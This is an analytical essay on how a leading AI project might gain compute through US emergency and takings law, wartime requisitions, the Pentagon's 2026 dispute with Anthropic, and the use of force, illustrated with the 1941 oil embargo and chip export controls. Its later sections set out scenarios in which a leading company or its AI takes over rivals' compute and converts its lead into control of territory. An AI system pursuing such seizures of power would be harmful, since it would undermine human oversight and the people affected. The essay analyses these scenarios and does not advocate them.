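If taxpayers pay the $26.3 billion, the leader pays nothing for compute it values at $35 billion. It would then want the order even if the machines were more useful where they already were. American settlers similarly had more reason to want wars when taxpayers paid for them. But a company that encourages its government to use such powers may later face them itself.

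### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main American law for directing industry. Title I of the act lets the president put federal contracts ahead of a company's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Under the Defense Production Act, a US agency can move its order ahead of other customers' orders by giving its contract a priority rating. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for servers could reach an American memory factory, though not one in South Korea. The government pays the normal price. A supplier may decline if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. Otherwise, deliberate refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Customers who get their goods late as a result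 can't sue the supplier for the delay, and the Act gives them no compensation.

Allocation goes further, letting the government tell a company to reserve capacity, stop using a material for certain purposes, or limit how much each user gets. To control the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips in 2026 might well meet both conditions.

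The government can use both powers to help a private company if it argues that national defence depends on doing so. In January 2001, the Clinton and Bush administrations used the Defense Production Act to make gas suppliers keep delivering to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, even though the suppliers feared it would not pay. An allocation order might similarly make a cloud company reserve machines for one lab and turn another away. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials, but such an order would be new, and the lab that was turned away would surely challenge it.

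The original Act also let the president requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. So under the current Act, a lab could lose its place in the queue and perhaps its cloud capacity, but it would still own its chips.

Most of the remaining powers are temporary too, and were due to end on 30 September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December, and the stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September includes a division of such extensions. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced funding to raise fuel production, according to CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that by early December the White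 House budget office was preparing for another stopgap until 31 March. Congress therefore seems to be keeping the Act in force through short extensions. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place rated orders under existing ones.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The president can declare a national emergency himself, which would weaken the limit.

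### Taking property for public use

The government can also take property outright. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires that the property be taken for public use and that the owner receive just compensation, which normally means market value. Courts base compensation on what the owner loses rather than what the taker gains. If a data centre would sell for 100 and is worth 400 to the leading project, its owner gets 100. A bottleneck supplier under American law could therefore lose the power to set its price by what the leading project can afford.

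In a shortage, an owner may get even less than the going price. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a tugboat whose price had risen with wartime demand. In 1949, the Supreme Court ruled that the compensation paid could exclude the part of the rise caused by the government's own needs. The Court was more generous that year to a laundry in Omaha that the Army had occupied for more than three years. The laundry had stopped serving its customers during the occupation, so the Court held that it could claim for lost trade as well as rent. A lab whose data centre the government temporarily took over could make a similar claim, but it would find it much harder to claim for a reduced chance of winning the AI race.

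Taking property for a private party can count as a public use. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for a private development that the city hoped would create jobs. On that reasoning, Congress could probably let officials take one lab's machines and sell them to another lab. But officials need a law that authorises the taking. They have broad powers to condemn land for federal projects, and can get title at once by depositing their estimate of the price with a court, but no comparable general law covers privately owned chips.

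The Military Selective Service Act, best known for the draft, also lets the president place compulsory orders for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses, the president can take over the plant in return for fair compensation. The president might use this power against a chip factory in Arizona, but not to supply a lab that sells to the public.

### Emergency powers and the steel mills

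Declaring an emergency gives a US president only the powers set out in particular laws. The most important of these laws for property is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him freeze property in which foreigners have an interest if the emergency concerns a threat from abroad. The owner keeps title but can't use or sell the property, and gets no payment. If foreigners attack the United States or fight a war against it, the president can also confiscate the property of those involved. He could use this power to give a hostile country's data centre to an American lab, but not to give Google's machines to OpenAI.

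President Harry Truman tried to act without such a law in April 1952, during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mills' managers kept running them for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. The draft law and the requisition title that expired the following year both allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

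In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he defies its wishes. A president who ordered one lab to give its data centres to another would probably lose in court unless Congress had already authorised it by law. The steel case was quick for a lawsuit, taking eight weeks from seizure to judgment, but a project six months ahead of its rivals could do a lot with the seized data centres in that time.

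| Power | Who is paid, and how much | Could it move compute to another lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The supplier, at its normal price | Yes for new chips and perhaps cloud time, if defence requires it |
| Allocation order | The supplier, for whatever it sells; perhaps nothing for capacity it must hold back | Perhaps, by reserving cloud capacity |
| Plant seizure under the draft law | The plant's owner, at fair compensation | No, only the armed forces may use the output |
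| Taking for public use | The owner, at market value | Yes, if Congress authorises it |
| Emergency economic powers | Usually nobody | Only a foreign enemy's compute |

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources and promises compensation, but no independent court could stop the leadership from going further. Informal pressure is often enough. In 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The state also owns the big telecoms companies, which run many data centres, and has been planning a national network to share computing power. But China has little computing power to share. Half of the compute its companies own would be only about 2.5% of the world total, far less than OpenAI uses.

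### The ships of 1917

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them. American yards were full of orders, many from foreign buyers. In June, Congress authorised the president to requisition ships and shipbuilding contracts. An owner who rejected the government's price would get 75% of it at once and could sue for more.

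On 3 August, the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government company, requisitioned more than 400 steel ships under construction. It took nearly every large merchant ship in the country's yards, including those ordered by Britain, an ally. The corporation paid the builders to continue the work, and the original buyers lost their ships.

Norwegian buyers had signed or bought contracts for ships before prices soared. The American government argued that it had taken the unfinished ships but not the contracts, so it did not owe the buyers the full value of their bargains. Norway took the dispute to arbitration in The Hague. On 13 October 1922, the tribunal decided that the United States had in effect taken the contracts too, and awarded about $12 million for 15 claims. It held that a state must pay foreign owners just compensation, set by an impartial tribunal if necessary. The American government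 disputed parts of the reasoning but paid in 1923.

AI companies hold similar places in the queue for chips. Suppose a lab orders chips for 60 and pays 20 in advance, and the market price then rises to 100. The lab still owes 40 for chips worth 100, so its contract is worth 60. A government that took over the contract and refunded only the advance would pay 20, but by the tribunal's reasoning it would owe 60.

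But the lab might get nothing if the government requisitioned the manufacturer's output instead. A company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing. A year later, the Court awarded compensation to an American company because the Fleet Corporation had taken over its contract for a ship. If officials took over a lab's order for a particular supercomputer, they would probably have to pay the lab, but if they claimed all of Nvidia's output for a year, they would pay Nvidia, and the labs waiting for chips would probably bear their own losses.

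The Norwegian case shows that a strong state may pay even when nobody can force it to, but payment took five years. A lab that waited that long for full compensation for its chips would have lost the race long before it was paid.

### Uranium for two bomb programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, bought most of its uranium. The richest known ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Edgar Sengier, who ran the mining company, had sent about 1,200 tons of ore to a warehouse in New York in 1940 to keep it from Germany. In September 1942, Colonel Kenneth Nichols called on Sengier and agreed within about half an hour to buy that ore, along with more still in the Congo. The Congo eventually supplied roughly two-thirds of the project's uranium.

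The Army could probably have requisitioned the ore in New York. But it also wanted the ore in Africa and needed Sengier's company to reopen the mine, so L in the buy-or-take condition was high. Sengier was also eager to sell to Germany's enemies. In 1944, the Belgian government in exile agreed to give the United States and Britain first claim on the Congo's uranium. As with American cotton, the purchase was voluntary only for the buyer and seller, since the company controlled the mine because of Belgium's colonial rule.

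The Manhattan Project's supply of Canadian uranium was less voluntary. The Canadian government expropriated the main mining company, Eldorado, in January 1944 and paid its shareholders $1.35 a share. The mine's customers then dealt with a friendly government instead of private owners.

The project relied on priority ratings to get steel, copper and equipment. Its early rating was too low to put its orders ahead of those for ordinary weapons. In September 1942, its new commander, Leslie Groves, demanded that Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, let the project use the top rating, AAA. When Nelson refused, Groves threatened to tell President Roosevelt that the project would have to end because the board would not cooperate. Nelson gave in. Suppliers were still paid, but they had to fill the project's orders before those of other customers.

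Copper was so scarce that even the Manhattan Project, with its high priority ratings, could not get enough. It borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of its uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later returned almost all of it. Because the government already owned the silver, it did not have to compel anyone to supply it.

The Manhattan Project compelled people to give up land because its sites had to be large, secret and ready quickly. At Oak Ridge, the Army acquired about 59,000 acres from around 1,000 families, some of whom had only two weeks to leave. It paid about $47 an acre on average, which many owners thought too little. At Hanford, in Washington State, landowners went to court, and juries often awarded more than the Army had offered. The Wanapum people, who had no title that the government recognised, also lost access to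 their home and fishing grounds there and received no payment.

The project seized uranium only from an enemy. In April 1945, an Anglo-American team found about 1,100 tons of ore near Stassfurt, in a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy, and removed it in a few days. Most of it had belonged to Sengier's company before Germany took it from Belgium. The Army had earlier bought uranium of the same origin from a company in New York. With the fighting nearly over, seizing the ore in Germany required little more than trucks, and it also kept the ore from the Soviet programme.

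The Soviet Union had few developed uranium mines and couldn't buy much. It got only a few hundred pounds of uranium compounds from the United States in 1943, and the Americans and British were buying up supplies elsewhere. In 1945, Soviet scientists searching Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic programme's scientific work, reportedly said the find saved about a year. The first Soviet reactor, which started in December 1946, used the captured material.

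The programme then needed ore every year, so it took control of mines. Czechoslovakia agreed in November 1945 to send its uranium to the Soviet Union. In occupied eastern Germany, the Soviet authorities ran mines as reparations, at first conscripting many of the workers and later attracting others with better pay and rations. Prisoners worked in parts of the Soviet Union's own uranium industry. Together these mines produced enough uranium for a first bomb test in August 1949.

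The United States and the Soviet Union both badly wanted uranium, but the United States could buy it from willing sellers, while the Soviet Union had to rely mostly on territory it occupied. A state that cannot buy advanced chips because another government controls the supply is closer to the Soviet position. The comparison is incomplete because conscripted labour can keep a uranium mine producing but is much less likely to keep a chip factory running.

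The Americans mostly obtained expertise by persuasion. The chemical company DuPont agreed to build and run the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Most leading scientists joined by choice, although the Army also assigned drafted technicians to the laboratories. Many of them believed they were racing Nazi Germany. An AI project under government control might find it harder to recruit people who thought the government was the danger.

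### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and had put its Claude models on classified networks, but it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was both essential to national security and a danger to it.

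The Pentagon might have demanded the existing model without the restrictions. Anthropic could have replied that its limits on use were part of its usual terms of sale, which a supplier doesn't have to give up for a rated order. The government could have answered that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat the purpose of the Act. I don't know which argument would have won.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic did not sell such a model. In the blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, notes that it is unclear whether the Act can compel new products, even ones as well defined as ventilators. In 2020, President Trump ordered General Motors to accept ventilator contracts, but the company was already preparing to make ventilators, so no court had to decide the question. Officials ordering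 a language model would also struggle to specify what they wanted, and some commentators thought that forced changes to a model's behaviour would raise new constitutional questions.

The Pentagon instead announced on 27 February that it would stop using Anthropic's products. A formal decision on 3 March described the company as a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

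Two courts ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier's good intentions made no difference.

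Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons later. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

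In the end, the government punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it, and nobody took any of the company's compute. The contract was worth about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late May, so the wider ban on contractors matters more. The dispute shows that an American lab can publicly resist its government and stay in business, but it would be a poor guide to a crisis in which Congress backed the president.

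### Shares, reserves and places in the queue

A government can also gain influence by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025, the United States bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, all of it from grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $10.7 billion. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

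Intel signed the agreement, and it might not have met the conditions attached to its grants. But if it had reason to fear that it would lose the grants by refusing, the deal was closer to a compelled purchase than to an ordinary investment. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its stake gives it no right to send Intel's output to a favoured lab, though Intel's managers now have another reason to listen to the government.

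The government can also use the Defense Production Act to pay for such stakes. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and in 2025 the Pentagon used the Act in a deal that made it the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earths company. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes for the 2027 budget year. The House bill would set rules for equity investments. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for supporting favoured industries.

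Some AI companies want the government to buy more compute. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the United States stores for emergencies. His example was Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos National Laboratory already had when researchers wanted to run OpenAI's o3 model on it.

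Unlike oil, the chips would soon need replacing, and Lehane says the supply should be "refreshable". The proposal takes nothing directly from other labs, but in a shortage the government's order would compete with theirs, and the government could use a priority rating to have its order filled first. OpenAI's models could also run on the reserve at public expense. Lehane cites a report that the White House had approved $9 billion for intelligence agencies to catch up on AI. At $3 an hour each, that would rent about 340,000 accelerators for a year.

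Other measures reserve or pool compute without taking a lab's machines. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data on one platform. The department has also offered federal land for private AI data centres, including land at Oak Ridge that the Army compelled families to sell in 1942.

The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by making chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. This would have given American buyers priority without their paying for it. Microsoft supported the act and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

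### Combining the leading projects

A government could do much more by putting most of the country's compute into one project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen in a fictional scenario based partly on about 25 war games. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI compute, acts first and begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Almost half of its compute goes to a group led by its best company, "DeepCent", which also receives more than 80% of new chips.

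The United States follows in one of the scenario's two endings, in which the leading company, "OpenBrain", slows down to make its AI safer. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced work at five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The sale, which would be a compelled purchase, raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

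Combining the companies could produce a share almost that large, since the five leading developers probably used a little under half of the compute running at the end of 2025. The law is a bigger obstacle. Title I lets the government put one customer ahead of another, but a forced sale of data centres looks much more like the requisition power that expired in 1953. A president might try a very broad reading of the Act, or Congress might pass a new law. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government will find a way to do it, and thinks the more important question is what would be left of the labs afterwards.

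In a scenario invented by jhallard, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to produce a model without some of its refusals. The staff deliver it, but take twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers leave, since they are rich enough to give up their shares and California law lets them join competitors. Their colleagues lose time reorganising. Investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered. The government has to rescue it and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

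This scenario is plausible, but jhallard chose each step to make coercion fail and left out staff who would stay for patriotism, money or interesting work. Meta's expensive recruitment of top researchers is better evidence. jhallard points out that it had not returned Meta to the leading labs by early 2026, so a government that hired or conscripted the same kind of people might not get a working team either. If American labs were seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as jhallard estimates, a lab that compulsion slowed to half its normal pace would lose that lead in 14 months.

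The objection applies much more strongly to seizing a lab than to seizing its machines. In *AI 2027*, the leader keeps its own staff and takes over other companies' data centres, so it needs little of those companies' knowledge. jhallard thinks reassigning an existing data centre could take only weeks if the new user can operate it. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests that a capable lab can make good use of a competitor's site, though SpaceX cooperated. A hostile handover would take longer, especially if the machines ran on Google's own chips and Google's engineers stayed away.

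The merger raises OpenBrain's compute 2.5-fold, about as much as world compute grows in a year. By a rough calculation, if progress were proportional to compute, the merger would still speed OpenBrain up unless disruption made the company more than 60% less effective. If progress grew only with the square root of compute, it would rise 1.58-fold, and a 37% loss of effectiveness would cancel the gain. Even 37% would be a large loss, but the merger also ends five separate research programmes, any of which might have found something OpenBrain missed.

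Companies would also build less if they expected to lose their machines. If fear of another forced sale led the four largest buyers to cut their 2026 spending plans by 10%, they would invest about $72 billion less a year. Full and prompt compensation would only partly reduce this loss, since investors build data centres hoping to earn much more than the centres cost. A government might accept the lost investment if it thought the race would end within a year.

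The value of a lab's staff depends on how much of the research still requires them. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research by the time the president orders the merger. Researchers who resigned then would take less of the company's ability with them, so a government would risk less by taking over the lab as well as its machines.

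## Whether purchase would give way to force

A government can compel sales only within its own borders. If an owner abroad refuses to sell, or the owner's government forbids the sale, the buyer has to go without or use force. A buyer may also be tempted to use force when nobody has refused to sell, if it has grown strong enough to take what it wants at little risk.

The best-documented refusals to sell concern oil. Japan in 1941 and the United States in 1973 both lost access to oil they had been buying from abroad, but only Japan went to war for it.

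### Japan tries to buy oil, 1940–41

In 1939, Japan got 81% of its imported oil from the United States and 14% from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to van den Berge's *Nederlands-Indië, de Japanse expansie en de Amerikaanse buitenlandse politiek, 1940-1942* (2003). Japan was fighting a war in China, and the United States was moving towards trade restrictions in response. After Germany overran the Netherlands in May 1940, Japan asked the Dutch colony, which had sold it 573,000 tons of oil in 1939, for a million tons a year. In September, it raised the demand to 3 million tons a year for five years.

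The oil belonged to private companies, mainly Shell and the American firm Stanvac. They calculated that they could supply about 2 million tons, and offered 1.85 million to leave the Dutch negotiator room to bargain. To his surprise, the Japanese accepted. The companies sold no aviation gasoline, and they insisted on being paid in guilders or dollars when the Japanese wanted to pay in yen, as Time's *Netherlands Indies* reported.

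Fear of an invasion helped Japan get this deal. In October 1940, President Roosevelt refused to cut off American oil because doing so might "force her into a military expedition against the Dutch East Indies". The American and British governments and the companies agreed that the companies should meet Japan's demands as far as possible. The sellers were to get hard currency, but they had reason to think that refusing would bring an attack, so the deal was partly a compelled purchase.

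A new Japanese envoy then asked for terms that would have drawn the colony into Japan's planned economic bloc. The Dutch prolonged the talks until June 1941 to gain time to arm and conceded almost nothing. In July, Japan occupied the rest of Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's bank accounts. Japan had agreed to pay for the extra Dutch oil in dollars, so the freeze cut off that oil as well as the American supply.

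Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes the cut-off to Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, who refused to license dollar payments while the president was away. Roosevelt let the decision stand when he returned. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a policy that began soon after the First World War.

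Japan predicted that its fuel oil would last two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It could have regained American oil by leaving its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrawing from China and Indochina. Japan was therefore already an aggressor when sellers turned it away. Its Cabinet Planning Board acknowledged in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) that Japan's plans for a new order in the region had hindered the oil talks with the Dutch.

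In late November, Japan was still telling its diplomats that any settlement must include 4 million tons of American oil a year. On 1 December, it decided on war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, according to *The 8th Imperial Conference* by JACAR, a Japanese public archive. The historian Akira Iriye, interviewed in *Japan's target*, thinks attacking only the Dutch colony might have made some sense in pure logic. But Japan could not be sure Britain and the United States would stay out, and it attacked them too.

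By March 1942, Japan had conquered the Dutch East Indies. It repaired many of the oil installations the Dutch had wrecked, but American submarines sank so many tankers that hardly any oil was reaching Japan by 1945.

### The United States studies an invasion, 1973–75

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States because it was supplying Israel in a war with Egypt and Syria. By the time they lifted the embargo in March 1974, the price of oil had risen from about $3 to $12 a barrel. The United States imported roughly 6 million barrels a day, so the increase cost it about $20 billion a year, or 1.3% of its GDP.

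Washington developed serious contingency plans in case of another embargo, according to Willner's *The 1975 congressional feasibility study on "Oil fields as military objectives"*. Early in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said publicly that a dispute over prices would not justify force, but that the "actual strangulation" of the industrial world might. Around the same time, 2,000 marines practised a landing in Sardinia. Their admiral told reporters that the United States didn't want to invade the Middle East but was prepared to, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The US and the Persian Gulf*.

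*Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975), a feasibility study that the Congressional Research Service wrote at Congress's request, found that American forces would have to seize the oil installations intact, hold them for months or years, repair any damage quickly, run them without the owners' help, and protect the tankers on their way home. Success would depend on the damage being slight and the Soviet Union staying out. Since nobody could guarantee either, the study concluded that an invasion would combine high costs with high risks.

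The National Interest's *The Time America Almost Invaded OPEC* adds political reasons against an invasion. The United States had just left Vietnam, a long occupation might have required a new draft, and its allies would probably not have taken part. The United States kept buying oil at the higher price.

### Expected trade and the fear of exploitation

The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory accounts for the different outcomes. He argues that leaders care more about how much they expect their country to trade in the future than about how much it trades now. Dependence on foreign suppliers makes them peaceful if they expect the supplies to continue and aggressive if they expect to lose them. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Copeland's book, discusses his example of a country that produces 100 units on its own and 110 by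 trading. If trade stops after the country has specialised, it produces only 85, and its leaders may prefer a war to that decline.

In 1941, Japan's leaders expected no more oil unless they gave up their conquests. The Arab producers, by contrast, wanted American money and resumed sales within five months. Japan's war planning also seems to have followed its expectations about oil. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a history of that planning, says that there were strong hopes of getting Dutch oil peacefully, and that in March 1941 the navy had made only an extremely rough study of a war with the United States and Britain.

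One reviewer, Patrick Shea, points out that Japan attacked after it had lost the oil, so its lack of trade at the time explains the attack about as well as its expectations of future trade do. He notes that a country that loses its trade can adjust, which would bring output in the example back from 85 to 100. Adjusting would have done little for Japan, which couldn't produce enough oil at any price. Another reviewer, Benjamin Fordham, objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years before them, and so left out countries that traded and stayed at peace. He adds that assassinations had helped to put uncompromising men in charge of Japan. They valued its status as a great power so highly that they chose a war many of them expected to lose.

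General research on trade and war doesn't settle whether purchase would give way to force. Most modern studies find that trade between two countries modestly reduces the chance of war between them, according to *Desperate Measures* (2020), but other scholars dispute this because countries at war often keep trading.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that a country expects its trade to deteriorate when a much stronger state controls what the country needs and cannot credibly promise not to exploit that position. The weaker country then invests less, because it expects to lose part of what it produces.

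Suppose that investing I produces 20√I. A country that keeps all its output does best by investing 100 and producing 200, a surplus of 100. If it expects to keep only 30%, it does best by investing 9 and producing 60, which leaves the two states a surplus of 51 to share. Now suppose that a war would cost them 30 in total and let the winner invest freely afterwards. War would then leave a surplus of 70, so no division of the 51 can satisfy both sides. If the country were strong enough to keep 60%, it would invest 36 and the surplus would be 84, which is more than war would leave, so both sides could do better by keeping the peace.

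In this model, a weak country can have more reason to fight than a stronger one. Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, so Japan was still much weaker but catching up when it attacked. The United States in 1973 faced suppliers who could raise prices but could not hold back its whole economy.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts more weight on fear, honour and misjudgement. Americans overestimated how well sanctions would deter Japan, and the Japanese underestimated how united an attack would make the United States.

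The cases also differ in simpler ways that don't depend on these theories. The United States produced about two-thirds of its own oil and could afford the rest even at four times the price. An invasion would also have risked a confrontation with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much expectations mattered.

### Chip export controls and Taiwan

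The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking equipment. Some of these rules have loosened. In January 2026, the American government began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, after President Trump said he would allow sales in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's best chips and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines remained off limits.

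Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) attributes much of America's lead to the export controls. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It recommends that the government stop smuggling, limit Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and tighten the rules on equipment, and estimates that this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and so would gain from these measures.

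Copeland's theory gives critics of the controls a serious argument. If Chinese labs bought their best chips from TSMC, China would lose that supply in a war over Taiwan. The controls remove that loss because China can't buy the chips anyway. A captured plant might be nearly useless, but China could still gain if the plant stopped supplying its rivals. The controls would then have reduced China's interest in keeping TSMC running, while everyone else still depended on it.

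One reply is that AI chips are a small part of what China would lose. A 2024 Bloomberg Economics study estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost China about 17% of its output, or over $3 trillion. Nvidia's chief executive has put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. Even if the chips were worth ten times their price to China, losing access to them would add only $500 billion to the cost of a war. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI industry, and Chinese companies still buy large numbers of less advanced chips there.

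China's position is also less desperate than Japan's was. Japan's ships couldn't move without oil, but the chips China already has will keep working, and Huawei makes more every year. Beijing has even discouraged companies from buying some chips that Washington allowed. China also controls a bottleneck, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics. When it announced sweeping controls on them in October 2025, Washington made concessions, and China postponed the measures for a year. Japan had no comparable way to retaliate against an embargo.

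Supporters of the controls can add that more compute would strengthen China's armed forces, which might make China more willing to attack.

These replies are convincing as long as AI is one industry among many. They are much weaker if Chinese leaders come to believe that AI will decide which country dominates the others. The controls would then harm China far more than an annual loss of $500 billion suggests, and a prediction that America will be two years ahead by 2028 would give Beijing a deadline, as dwindling fuel gave Japan one. By the same reasoning, tighter controls could be most dangerous if they worked as well as Anthropic hopes.

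### A lead that makes force cheaper

A leader might turn to force even if everyone were still willing to sell. Kokotajlo describes a leader that buys its way to a self-sufficient robot economy and by the end has almost no use for money. But other countries still hold most of the world's territory and will eventually develop similar AI. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the leader must at some point turn its economic advantage into control of that territory, unless it expands into space instead. He argues that if technology were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of military progress.

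As the lead grows, every term on the right of the buy-or-take condition, p > dV + F + qP + L, may fall. The leader's AI can run captured factories, so less of their value is lost. Using force costs less, fewer countries can punish the leader, and the leader needs less from its suppliers in future. The table extends the earlier example of an input worth 100 with invented figures for a larger lead.

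| Situation | Price | dV | F | qP | L | Total cost of taking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 60 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 65 | Buy |
| Large lead, same price | 60 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25 | Take |
| Large lead, payment in goods that the leader makes cheaply | 12 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25 | Buy |

A more productive leader can also pay more easily. If its AI can develop a medicine with a fifth of the resources it once took, the leader can give a mining company the same benefit as before while using a fifth of the resources. If money is almost worthless to the leader, saving money gives it little reason to steal.

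But sellers may also notice that money is losing its value. They might then ask for robots, a share of the leader's territory in space, or its best AI. Kokotajlo expects the leader to refuse to sell anything that would let others compete with it. If sellers want only those things, buying becomes expensive again. The leader may also use force to stop a rival from catching up, however low the price of compute.

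Before it could take compute by force, a leading company would have to get around its own country's laws. Kokotajlo thinks it might persuade the government to combine the country's compute in one project to beat China, run by the company's managers or its AI. Its competitors would then lose their machines through a political decision. Governments are restrained by elections, courts and officials who may refuse orders, although AI that can do the officials' work would weaken that last restraint.

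Being spread across several countries also protects suppliers. Suppose a leader needs working factories in five countries and has an 80% chance of capturing each one intact. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all five is only 33%. With a 95% chance for each, it rises to 77%. A country that attacked all five would probably also face a wider war, perhaps with nuclear powers. By the time a leader was strong enough to ignore these risks, it might be able to build its own factories instead of buying from the suppliers or seizing theirs.

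Land, energy and minerals are different, because a leader can't engineer more territory on Earth. Their owners can't rely on the leader needing their skills, so Thompson's argument that a patient taker spares productive people barely applies to them.

### A promise the leader may not keep

A leading project that intends to keep buying compute would want others to believe it, but would have difficulty convincing them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides could both gain from an agreement, but both know that one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Monteiro and Debs describe standard versions by James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006), in which a declining state attacks before its position gets worse.

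Suppose the leader and a rival divide benefits worth 100 this year and 300 over all later years. If they went to war today, the rival would have a 50% chance of winning, and the winner would get everything. Each side would lose 15 from the fighting, whoever won. War today is therefore worth 185 to the rival: half of 400, which is 200, minus 15.

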